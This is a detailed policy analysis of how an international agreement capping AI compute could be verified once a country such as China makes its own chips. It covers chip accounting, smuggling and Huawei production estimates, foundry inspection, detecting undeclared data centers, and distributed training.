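# Verifying AI compute limits by observing data centers when chips are made domestically

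## What a verifier has to establish about a country's computing power

A compute limit is an agreed cap on the computing power used for artificial intelligence (AI). Several groups of researchers have proposed such caps as the core of an international agreement, usually with the United States and China as the main parties. They reason that the most capable AI systems need thousands of specialized chips working together for months, and that chips, unlike software, are physical objects someone can count. A state will comply only if it can tell whether its rivals are complying, so every proposal needs some form of verification.

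*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, argues for checking computing power partly because so few companies supply it. One of them, Taiwan's TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. This concentration helps a verifier only while states buy from the same few suppliers. Once a state makes its own chips, the easiest places to count them are inside its borders, and outsiders have to rely more on what they can learn about its data centers. As of December 2026, this is still a prospect, because China makes far fewer advanced chips than it wants.

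An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI, describes the standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall that holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws about 10 kilowatts. Air cannot remove that much heat from an AI rack, so liquid carries it away and large machines outside the building release it into the atmosphere. Those machines are a large part of why it may be possible to check a compute limit from a distance.

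### What a limit can cap

The most common kind of cap applies to a single training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a pair of numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that four of them cap training runs, at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The size of a run depends on how fast the chips work, how long they run, and how busy the operator keeps them. Observing a data center from outside gives some indication of the chips' speed, but almost none of whether they were used to train a prohibited model or to answer customers' questions.

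Evidence about training runs therefore has to come mostly from inside the data centers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which an operator declares what its chips did, proves it by re-running samples of the work, and adds up the total. If the remaining capacity was too small for a forbidden run, the chips did not do one. The totals are inexact, though, because chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. An operator might report a run of 10^25 FLOP when the hardware performed 1.5 × 10^25.

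A cap can also limit the computing speed of a single site, measured in FLOP per second. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would prohibit sites above 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second, or roughly 5,000 and 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, counting operations on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, runs at about 2 × 10^21, which is 20 times the looser limit. Outside observation is most useful for this kind of cap, because it applies to a physical facility at a fixed location. The obvious way around the cap is distributed training, in which a developer trains one model on chips at several sites. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately assume that distributed training will lose little efficiency, and conclude that a verifier would have to cover small data centers as well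 as large ones.

The broadest cap limits a country's total stock of chips. To confirm compliance, a verifier cannot rely on inspecting a single building. It needs either a complete list of sites or a complete count of chips, including those in storage, which draw no power and give off no heat. Plan A, a 2026 proposal for a US-Chinese deal, takes this approach. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that both countries would know where all the chips are, so neither would have to trust the other.

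In practice, a strict cap on training runs requires much the same work from the verifier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, as well as any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at their theoretical top speed for a year perform almost exactly 10^24 operations. To enforce a limit on such small groups of chips, the verifier has to find nearly every AI chip in the country, which is why the plan starts with locating existing chips and tracking new ones.

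### Units

Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database divides the chips' total peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP per second, the figure for one H100. The unit covers only peak arithmetic speed, not memory or the links between chips, which also affect how well a large cluster trains a model.

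An outside observer can estimate a data center's electricity use more easily than its number of chips. Some of the electricity goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses, and the rest, called IT power, runs the computers. The ratio of the facility's total power to its IT power is the facility overhead. Epoch AI assumes an overhead of 1.2 at peak for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, so a site that draws 140 megawatts at full load has about 117 megawatts of IT power if one of those companies built it and 100 if not. Not all of the IT power reaches the AI chips, because servers also contain ordinary processors and networking gear. Epoch AI calculates that with current Nvidia equipment and an overhead of 1.4, only about 41 of every 100 megawatts entering the facility reach the AI chips.

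The last step is to estimate compute per megawatt, the number of H100-equivalents that one megawatt of IT power can run. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1,000 for H100s. More efficient chips provide more compute per megawatt, so the verifier has to know which chip model the data center uses. Epoch AI usually infers the model from estimates of which company owned which chips, assuming that a chip goes into service about one quarter after its sale. Domestic production weakens this inference too. If outsiders cannot see who bought which chips, they lose part of the chip count and part of their basis for converting megawatts into computing power.

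### From the foundry to the data center

A chip starts in a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs by printing circuits onto silicon wafers. The most advanced foundries use extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. An outsider could count the wafers a foundry produces, or use the number of lithography machines to set an upper bound on its output. A wafer count is an imperfect measure of working chips, because some chips on each wafer fail testing and foundries treat the failure rate as a trade secret.

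The next step is packaging, where a plant joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. This is a better place to count because finished chips leave the plant. A verifier can also check the count against memory deliveries, which limit how many chips anyone can package. Koopmanschap and Barten name only three firms that make the memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). Server makers then mount the chips on boards and build the boards into racks, which produces sales records and serial numbers. If the goods cross a border, customs officers record them. Finally, technicians install the racks in a data center, the only point on the route where the chips stay for years.

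For a country that imports its AI chips, most of these counting points are in other countries. When the whole supply chain is domestic, only the verifier's view of the data center stays roughly the same. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists local manufacture as a way to defeat the analysis of customs data, and classes inspections of chip plants among the methods that need the inspected state's permission. The verifier loses the foreign counting points in stages, since a state that makes its own processors but imports lithography machines or memory still leaves evidence abroad.

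### The accounting identity

Counts along this route matter because they feed a simple sum. Chip accounting means checking that the chips a state made or bought match those it has declared, retired or destroyed:

opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements = closing stock

Nuclear inspectors have used the same identity for decades. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* defines that term as the difference between the amount expected from the accounting records and the amount found in a physical inventory. For uranium powder, some difference is normal because every measurement has an error. For items that can be counted individually, the difference should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. Chips can be counted individually, so in principle a discrepancy of even one chip would call for an investigation.

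A tally of a country's chips is reliable only if the verifier knows every figure in it independently of the state's reports. In a hypothetical case, a state makes 200,000 H100-equivalents in a year, puts 100,000 of them in a secret site and reports only the other 100,000.

| H100-equivalents | Verifier counts production | Verifier relies on the state's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 500,000 | 500,000 |
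| Production | + 200,000 | + 100,000 |
| Imports | + 100,000 | + 100,000 |
| Exports | − 20,000 | − 20,000 |
| Retirements | − 30,000 | − 30,000 |
| Closing stock the books predict | 750,000 | 650,000 |
| Closing stock inspectors find at declared sites | 650,000 | 650,000 |
| Missing | 100,000 | 0 |

If the verifier counts chips at the factory, the secret site shows up as a gap of 100,000 chips, even if nobody knows where it is. If the verifier relies on the country's own production figure, the country can leave those chips out and no gap appears. An outside estimate of production helps more the narrower its range, because any uncertainty about production carries over in full to the estimate of hidden chips. If analysts can say that output was between 150,000 and 250,000, at least 50,000 chips are missing. If they can say only that it was between 100,000 and 300,000, the 100,000 chips accounted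 for could be all the country made.

A state could also cheat on two other lines of the account, the opening stock and retirements. The opening stock comes from the baseline declaration, the first inventory a state hands over, and chips missing from it are never counted. For retirements, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programs, warns in its safeguards glossary that a plant can use unverified entries for waste and losses to make its account balance. A state could do the same with chips by writing off working hardware as broken, so a careful verifier would want to watch retired chips being destroyed.

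Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip enters a monitored facility, a verifier needs to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement begins. But if a country makes its own chips and nobody outside can count them, the verifier has to keep searching, and there may be more hidden capacity to find each year.

### Declared sites and undeclared sites

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of verification on the difference between declared sites, which are data centers that a state has reported under the agreement, and undeclared sites, which the state has not reported. For declared computing power, the paper calls for the verifier to confirm that the reported work is what the chips actually did, that this work obeys the rules, and that no large block of capacity at those sites goes unexplained. The verifier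 also has to establish that there are no undeclared clusters of chips, whether in an unreported hall of a known data center or in a separate building. The paper defines a cluster as computing power equal to thousands of high-end chips under one owner's control, even if the chips are in many places.

To check a cap on hardware, a verifier has to establish whether the declared sites match the state's description, including the number and model of chips, and whether the state has any other sites.

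A verifier that is good at catching violations at declared sites cannot use that to make up for being poor at finding secret ones, or the reverse. Baker and colleagues argue that a state trying to cheat undetected will choose whichever route is least likely to expose it. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 20% of those at secret sites, the chance of catching such a state is about 20%. Baker and colleagues add that this rule is approximate, since a state could combine small violations of both kinds.

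The question about undeclared sites is harder to answer, mainly because inspectors don't know where to look. At a declared site, they can check the declaration, and an operator who refuses them entry gives them grounds for suspicion. At a site they don't know about, the operator never has to refuse. Finding one hidden data center would prove a violation, but searching a thousand warehouses without finding one would provide little evidence that none exists.

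Koopmanschap and Barten note that the parties can cut power to a known facility if monitoring fails, and can halt the chip factories if they can't track new chips. If the search for unknown facilities fails, the parties have nothing comparable to shut off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the first part of verification to break down as smaller amounts of computing power come to matter. Finding every data center is hard even when no one is deliberately hiding them. Epoch AI, which looks for large AI data centers through news, permits and satellite images, estimated on December 3, 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

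Nuclear inspectors have far more practice at verification, yet the IAEA's record shows the same gap. After discovering undeclared nuclear activities in some states, the agency set out in the 1990s to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency examined 137 states for 2024 that had both a full safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives it more information and access to more places. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of these states. For 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. These results show how much longer the broader finding takes, even where states have agreed to extra scrutiny, but they are not evidence that any of the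 61 cheated.

### What a verifier can see without permission

A verifier can collect only some of the evidence without the other state's cooperation. National technical means are the satellites and other remote sensors that a state uses to check another state without entering it. The phrase goes back to the arms control agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, the two sides agreed to verify these agreements without on-site inspections and not to interfere with each other's means of doing so. Wasil and colleagues use the term more broadly to include whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence, though these work quite differently from satellites.

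A verifier can gather evidence about data centers from construction and cooling equipment visible from above, heat, electricity use, and what inspectors and their instruments find inside. It would compare this evidence with whatever chip counts the supply chain still provides. It is unclear how much a verifier could rely on this evidence. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement, less robust than instruments attached to the chips or interviews with the people who run them. But instruments and interviews require a known site, or at least a known employee, and a state hiding computing power will disclose neither.

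## Counting chips at the factory and the point of sale

No agreement yet requires anyone to count China's AI chips, but US export controls have given analysts a reason to try since October 2022. Their estimates give a fair idea of how well chip accounting works while a country still buys chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the computing power Chinese companies have obtained by every route and estimates the total at 2.8 million H100e, with 90% confidence that it is between 1.8 and 4.8 million.

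| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100e) | Range | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Chinese companies' own chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 2 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 3 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 7 |

The figure for legal imports is the least uncertain because Nvidia and AMD publish their accounts. From late 2022, Nvidia also designed some chips only for the Chinese market, so almost any sale of an H800 or H20 was a sale to China. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide under one name before the controls began.

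### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's computing power but only about 3% of the world's. A verification system that traced 97% of the world's chips to their lawful owners could therefore still miss a third of one country's computing power.

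Epoch AI made the estimate twice, from opposite ends of the trade. One version starts with chips diverted from the legitimate supply chain outside China. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equal to 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of that computing power. In the larger one, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of them there. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centers. Chip accounting is meant to expose gaps like these missing 50,000 chips, but the gap alone doesn't show that they went to China.

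Epoch AI discounts the total for false or exaggerated allegations, then divides it by the share of smuggling that it thinks investigators have detected. Nobody knows that share, so Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range from 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 10% to 60%). Dividing by 80% increases the total by a quarter, while dividing by 10% multiplies it by ten, so this input alone can change the estimate eightfold. The diversion method gives a median of 530,000 H100e, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

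The other version starts with resale inside China, where selling the chips is legal and vendors have to be visible enough to attract customers. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. Following an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, it assumes 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The result is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

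Epoch AI runs many simulations of each estimate and averages the results, giving diversion more weight because it rests on more documented quantities. Averaging narrows the range, which would be fully justified only if the two estimates had independent errors. But they share some evidence, so the published range is probably somewhat too narrow. Five of the cases appear in both estimates, and Epoch AI can't tell how many of the servers that reporters saw on sale in China came from the Supermicro scheme.

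New cases also change these numbers considerably. ChinaTalk raised its estimate of the computing power smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro indictment. More cases have surfaced since Epoch AI published in April. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in a case involving 130 Nvidia B300 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) describes another $300 million of servers, or about 17,000 H100e if they had the same computing power per dollar as those in the Supermicro case.

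A verifier with treaty rights would do better than this, since it could demand sales records and visit buyers. But visits can fail too. Fox News reports that, according to the indictment, the Supermicro defendants set up thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff. To expose them, an inspector would have had to switch the machines on rather than just count cabinets.

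An agreement would also have to settle who owns computing power located abroad. Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which are the largest source of computing power in ChinaTalk's tally. Ownership is also unclear inside the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes Chinese-owned companies there that leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

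### Silicon sold to a front company

The largest known failure happened at the foundry. US controls barred Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, from having its Ascend chips made at TSMC. Huawei still obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies (bare processors, before packaging) from TSMC, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis. In a separate study of Huawei's output, Epoch AI says that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company, Sophgo.

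Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses two of these dies and equals about 0.77 H100e. The 2.9 million dies would therefore make 1.45 million chips, or about 1.1 million H100e before any losses in packaging. That is well above Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips. TSMC would have known exactly how many wafers it sold, but it was wrong about who the customer was. A count at a foundry is therefore of little use to a verifier unless someone also checks whose design is on the wafer and where the dies go next.

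Memory followed a similar route, this time mostly legally. On December 2, 2024, the United States announced controls on high-bandwidth memory, with full compliance required by December 31. Patel and colleagues calculate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, out of 13 million that China obtained from all foreign suppliers. A 910C needs eight stacks, so the 13 million were enough for 1.6 million chips. A compute limit with an announced starting date would give states the same incentive to stockpile, so the baseline declaration would need to cover loose dies and memory as well as finished chips.

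### What outsiders think China produces

These imported parts make it hard to say how many chips China produced even in 2025. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire reports that the US Commerce Department expected 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's shipments at 805,000, and Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. Some of this fourfold spread may come from differences in what was counted, because Patel and colleagues include chips made with TSMC dies. McGuire raises the possibility that SMIC, China's leading foundry, made few or none of the Ascend 910 dies, in which case most "Chinese production" in 2025 was packaging.

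The estimates for 2026 differ even more. Those from Patel and colleagues and from McGuire are converted here at 0.77 H100e per 910C and 0.5 H100e per Ascend 950, a newer chip.

| Estimate for 2026 | Ascend chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese memory only | 250,000–300,000 | 190,000–230,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 1,000,000 | 640,000 |
| Epoch AI, median | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |
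| McGuire, high case | 2,000,000 | 1,300,000 |

McGuire assumes his cases rather than deriving them. He takes the upper end of public forecasts as his median and doubles it for the high case, which suits his aim of showing that Huawei trails Nvidia even on generous numbers. The other two estimates start from the memory supply, because both sets of analysts think SMIC can make far more dies than China has memory for.

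Epoch AI builds its total from four supplies of memory:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips with a slower, cheaper kind of memory that a Chinese supplier can probably provide
- 430,000 910Cs with foreign memory from the stockpile, which smuggling in 2025 helped to preserve
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 950DTs with newly smuggled memory

Some of these lines are much more reliable than others. The first is a production target that Tom's Hardware reported. The stockpile line uses known trade quantities and assumes that Huawei received 80% of that trade. For the Chinese memory, Epoch AI takes SemiAnalysis's forecast of how many wafers the memory maker CXMT will devote to it and assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the output. It also allows for capacity that arrives only late in the year and a five-month delay between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. Those two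 timing assumptions cut the result to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Epoch AI calls the smuggling figure highly speculative. It counts two distributors' monthly revenue above their normal sales as contraband memory, at an assumed $15 per gigabyte.

The two groups' estimates for Chinese high-bandwidth memory nearly agree, at roughly a quarter of a million chips. Most of the difference between their totals comes from the 950PR. In 2025, Patel and colleagues judged slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Huawei then designed the 950PR around slower memory, for the stage of answering a query when the model reads the prompt and memory speed matters less. A verifier who counted only high-bandwidth memory would have missed half of Huawei's expected output for the year.

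Epoch AI's median also matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* describes an earlier plan, which Bloomberg obtained from people familiar with it, for 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across the range. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders' models and insiders' leaks may draw on the same industry talk. A state hiding chips would also try harder to prevent leaks from its companies. Huawei is only part of the total, since its competitor Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

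### A calculation from wafers

If memory were plentiful, an analyst would have to start from the foundry:

chips = wafers started × share used for AI chips × dies per wafer × yield × packaging success ÷ dies per chip

Yield is the fraction of dies that work. It falls quickly as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are scattered at random, yield = e^(−defect density × die area). Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter phone processor with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, an 800-square-millimeter die would have a yield of 12%. The same formula gives about 18% for the 910C's 665-square-millimeter dies and 35% for the 950's 400-square-millimeter dies. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank its dies.

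The calculation below applies the formula to a year of Ascend 950 production.

| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers per month | 20,000 | 60,000 | Low: implied by SMIC's reported expansion plan. High: forecast by Patel and colleagues |
| Share used for Ascend dies | 10% | 33% | Guess |
| Dies per wafer | 143 | 143 | Geometry of a 300 mm wafer |
| Yield | 35% | 60% | Guess |
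| Packaging success | 80% | 80% | Epoch AI's assumption |
| Dies per chip | 2 | 2 | Huawei's design |
| **Chips per year** | **480,000** | **8.2 million** | |

In the low case, SMIC starts 240,000 advanced wafers a year and uses 24,000 of them for Ascends. These hold 3.4 million dies, of which 1.2 million work. Each chip uses two dies, and a fifth of the packaged chips fail, which leaves 480,000. The high case produces 17 times as many chips because wafer capacity and the share used for Ascends are each about three times as high, and yield is 1.7 times as high.

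Even estimates of wafer capacity differ. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants a fivefold increase to 100,000 wafers a month on its most advanced processes, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. Patel and colleagues give 45,000 for the end of 2025 and call that conservative.

Current estimates are much tighter than this only because memory is scarce, which lets an analyst ignore uncertainty about the parts that aren't. But memory may not stay scarce. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise the wafers it devotes to high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. If dies become the scarce part again, a verifier will have only the wafer calculation, and its 17-fold spread would make chip accounting nearly useless.

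### How much China still depended on imports in December 2026

By Epoch AI's breakdown, about a third of the Ascends that Huawei makes in 2026 contain foreign high-bandwidth memory. Those chips supply about 40% of the year's computing power because most of them are the more powerful 910C. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out during 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on memory that is made in China or smuggled in. Epoch AI projects that Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone would support about 1 million H100e a year by 2028. Its much rougher calculation for 2030, which makes optimistic assumptions about memory factories, gives 12 to 18 million.

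Demand is well ahead of this. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September 2026 that supply could not keep up. Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them. DeepSeek, one of the best-known, tried to train a model on Ascends with Huawei's engineers on hand, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Its V4 model of April 2026 was partly trained on Ascends, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* notes that Huawei has not specified which stage of training used them.

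The most striking evidence in the other direction is Bloomberg's July 20, 2026 report that the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had finished a one-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips and had begun to operate part of it. According to The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre*, the report cited a single unnamed source, did not name the chip model, and described several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment.

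The site could draw a gigawatt, but it may draw far less now. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, needs about two kilowatts, a full site would hold 500,000 chips, a third of all the Ascend chips Epoch AI expects in 2026. Five clusters of 10,000 chips would need only a tenth of the power. The site is most likely real and still largely empty. Even so, it shows that a Chinese company is prepared to plan at this scale around domestic chips. The outside world learned of the site from a leak rather than from any record of sales.

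China's dependence on imported chips could also increase again. In December 2025 the US government said it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip far more powerful than the H20. According to McGuire, exports of 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce domestically in a year until 2028 or 2029. The US approved sales to ten Chinese companies in May 2026, but Forkast reports that the deals then stalled because Beijing had not cleared them. Nvidia's sales records would let outsiders count every H200 that arrived legally. Export controls therefore have a drawback for verifiers, because they give China a reason to replace these chips with domestic ones that outsiders can't count.

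### What a foundry reveals from outside

Investment in a foundry is hard to hide because it requires a large building and rare machines. Patel and colleagues have traced a network of new plants that they believe Huawei owns and operates, with large clean rooms under construction. They also estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Foreign toolmakers' accounts provide further evidence. Epoch AI notes that Besi, a Dutch maker of machines for bonding dies together, earned about 27% of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter.

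An analyst can use such evidence to estimate how many wafers a plant could process. The estimate is less certain for SMIC than for TSMC because SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet machines. It prints fine circuits by exposing each layer several times with older equipment, and the number of wafers a machine can finish depends on how many passes each wafer needs. Equipment purchases will also become harder to trace. Huawei has set up its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, and purchases from a domestic supplier need not appear in any foreign company's accounts.

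Actual output is much harder to see from outside the plant, and yield can't be seen at all. Electricity use could show that a plant is running, and perhaps that it has added a production line, but the machines draw power whether they are making AI chips or phone processors. Deliveries are even less informative because wafers travel in carriers of 25, so 20,000 wafers a month fill 800 carriers, or a few truckloads.

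The worst gap may be in knowing which products a plant makes. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's AI chips compete with Cambricon's and with phone processors for the same SMIC production lines. Patel and colleagues note that Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi can still buy processors from TSMC, which lets SMIC give more of its wafers to AI. A plant that moved from 10% AI chips to 20% would double its AI chip output without any new construction.

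### What inspectors could count inside

Inspectors with access could replace most of the guesses in the wafer calculation with measurements. They could count wafers entering the production line and identify the product from its photomasks, the stencils that carry a chip's circuit pattern, since each design needs its own set. Test machines record which dies work, and the packaging plant receives both the dies and the memory, so inspectors could check its records against each other.

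Inspectors would need to check yield most carefully, because a foundry could hide good dies among its rejects. If SMIC used 24,000 wafers a year for Ascends, as in the low case above, and declared a yield of 35% when the true yield was 45%, it could hide 343,000 working dies a year, enough for about 137,000 chips. Inspectors could prevent this by retesting samples of the rejected dies and watching the plant destroy the rest.

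Foundries guard this information closely. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of confirming that nobody has tampered with a chip during design or manufacture. It finds that no single technique is sufficient and recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the most critical chips. It also suggests using neutral third parties as verifiers and sharing data in ways that keep commercial secrets private. Both ideas would suit a count of wafers, because the inspecting state needs to know the total but not the details of the manufacturing process.

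Even complete access would leave past production uncertain. Inspectors who arrived in 2027 could count wafers from then on, but for earlier years they would have to rely on the plant's own records, which the state would have had time to edit, and on outside estimates, which for 2025 alone range from 200,000 to 805,000 chips.

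## The argument for tracking chips rather than buildings

Since counts of domestic chips are so uncertain, a verifier might prefer to look for data centers. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued against relying on this in 2024. MIRI also produced the plan to monitor any group of more than 16 H100s. In "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers", an appendix to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart give three reasons: sites large enough to matter may still be too small to find, chips are closer to what an agreement regulates, and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch. Under their proposal, a verifier would locate every AI chip once, then track it with cameras or with circuits in the chip that report its location.

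### A site too small to find

Scher and Thiergart give the example of a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which draws about 6 megawatts, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips and draw 120 megawatts in total, but no single site would draw more than about 6.

If one of these sites runs its chips at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed, a common assumption for large training runs, it performs 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. It would exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in four days and a cap of 10^25 in 39. All 20 sites could perform about 5 × 10^26 in 100 days if they worked together as well as one data center. That is about the size of the training run for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes as the largest up to that time. One small site is therefore enough to break a low cap, and a cheating state needs to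 link its sites only if the cap is fairly high.

Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide each cluster if it had the chips. They cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough to house such a cluster. A state could also avoid the public grid by using reactors like the US Navy's, which number at least 100 and can each supply tens of megawatts or more. Some H100s are air-cooled, and Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could disguise any remaining differences in cooling equipment. Nobody has tested these judgments by hiding a cluster and asking analysts to find it.

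Newer equipment also takes up less space. Epoch AI's figures imply that one of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks has the computing power of about 200 H100s, so about 25 racks could replace 5,000 H100s.

Domestic chips help the verifier slightly, because Huawei's use more electricity for the same work. At about two kilowatts per 910C, computing power equal to that of 100,000 H100s would draw about 260 megawatts, whereas the H100s would draw around 150 megawatts with cooling. But if the Huawei chips were split among 20 sites, each site would need only 13 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a data center.

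### Training one model in many places

In the simplest form of large-scale training, many groups of chips hold identical copies of a model. Each group works through different data and calculates a gradient, a list of small corrections to the model's parameters. The groups then average their gradients and update their copies before continuing, which requires very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits per second would take about 5,000 years, because the run needs about 235,000 exchanges and each would take about eight days.

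Distributed training avoids most of these exchanges. In the best-known method, DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then average their changes and continue training from the result. With 500 steps between exchanges, they need 500 times less bandwidth, and the model is only slightly worse. Developers can also compress the changes before sending them.

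*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that use these methods to link their own data centers from communities that use them to pool chips over the internet. A state would be more like the companies, since it could assign its own chips to the work and reserve good cables between sites.

Companies have had strong results training models across linked data centers. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, with roughly 1,500 chips in each, at over 96% of the speed of a single site. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes how Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can provide. In tests on Google's Gemma 4 models, the method averaged 64.1% accuracy on benchmarks, against 64.4%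 for ordinary training. It also worked with two generations of Google's chips in one run, so a state might be able to use older chips that it had left out of its baseline declaration.

Google designed this version of DiLoCo to tolerate equipment failures, and the remaining sites continue training when one drops out, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). The largest tests simulated failures among 2.4 million chips, but the real experiments used only thousands. If the method works as well at full scale, inspectors who found and closed one of 20 equal sites would remove about 5% of the computing power without stopping the training run.

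Training over the ordinary internet is further behind. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained with volunteers who each contributed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, though Llama 2 was old by then and the two models were trained on different data. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes training an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips, at 63% of the efficiency of an H100 data center.

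*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports a less successful run across three supercomputers with different hardware. The small model it produced had a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for one trained in a single place (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Communication took only 6% of the time, so slow links cannot explain much of the gap.

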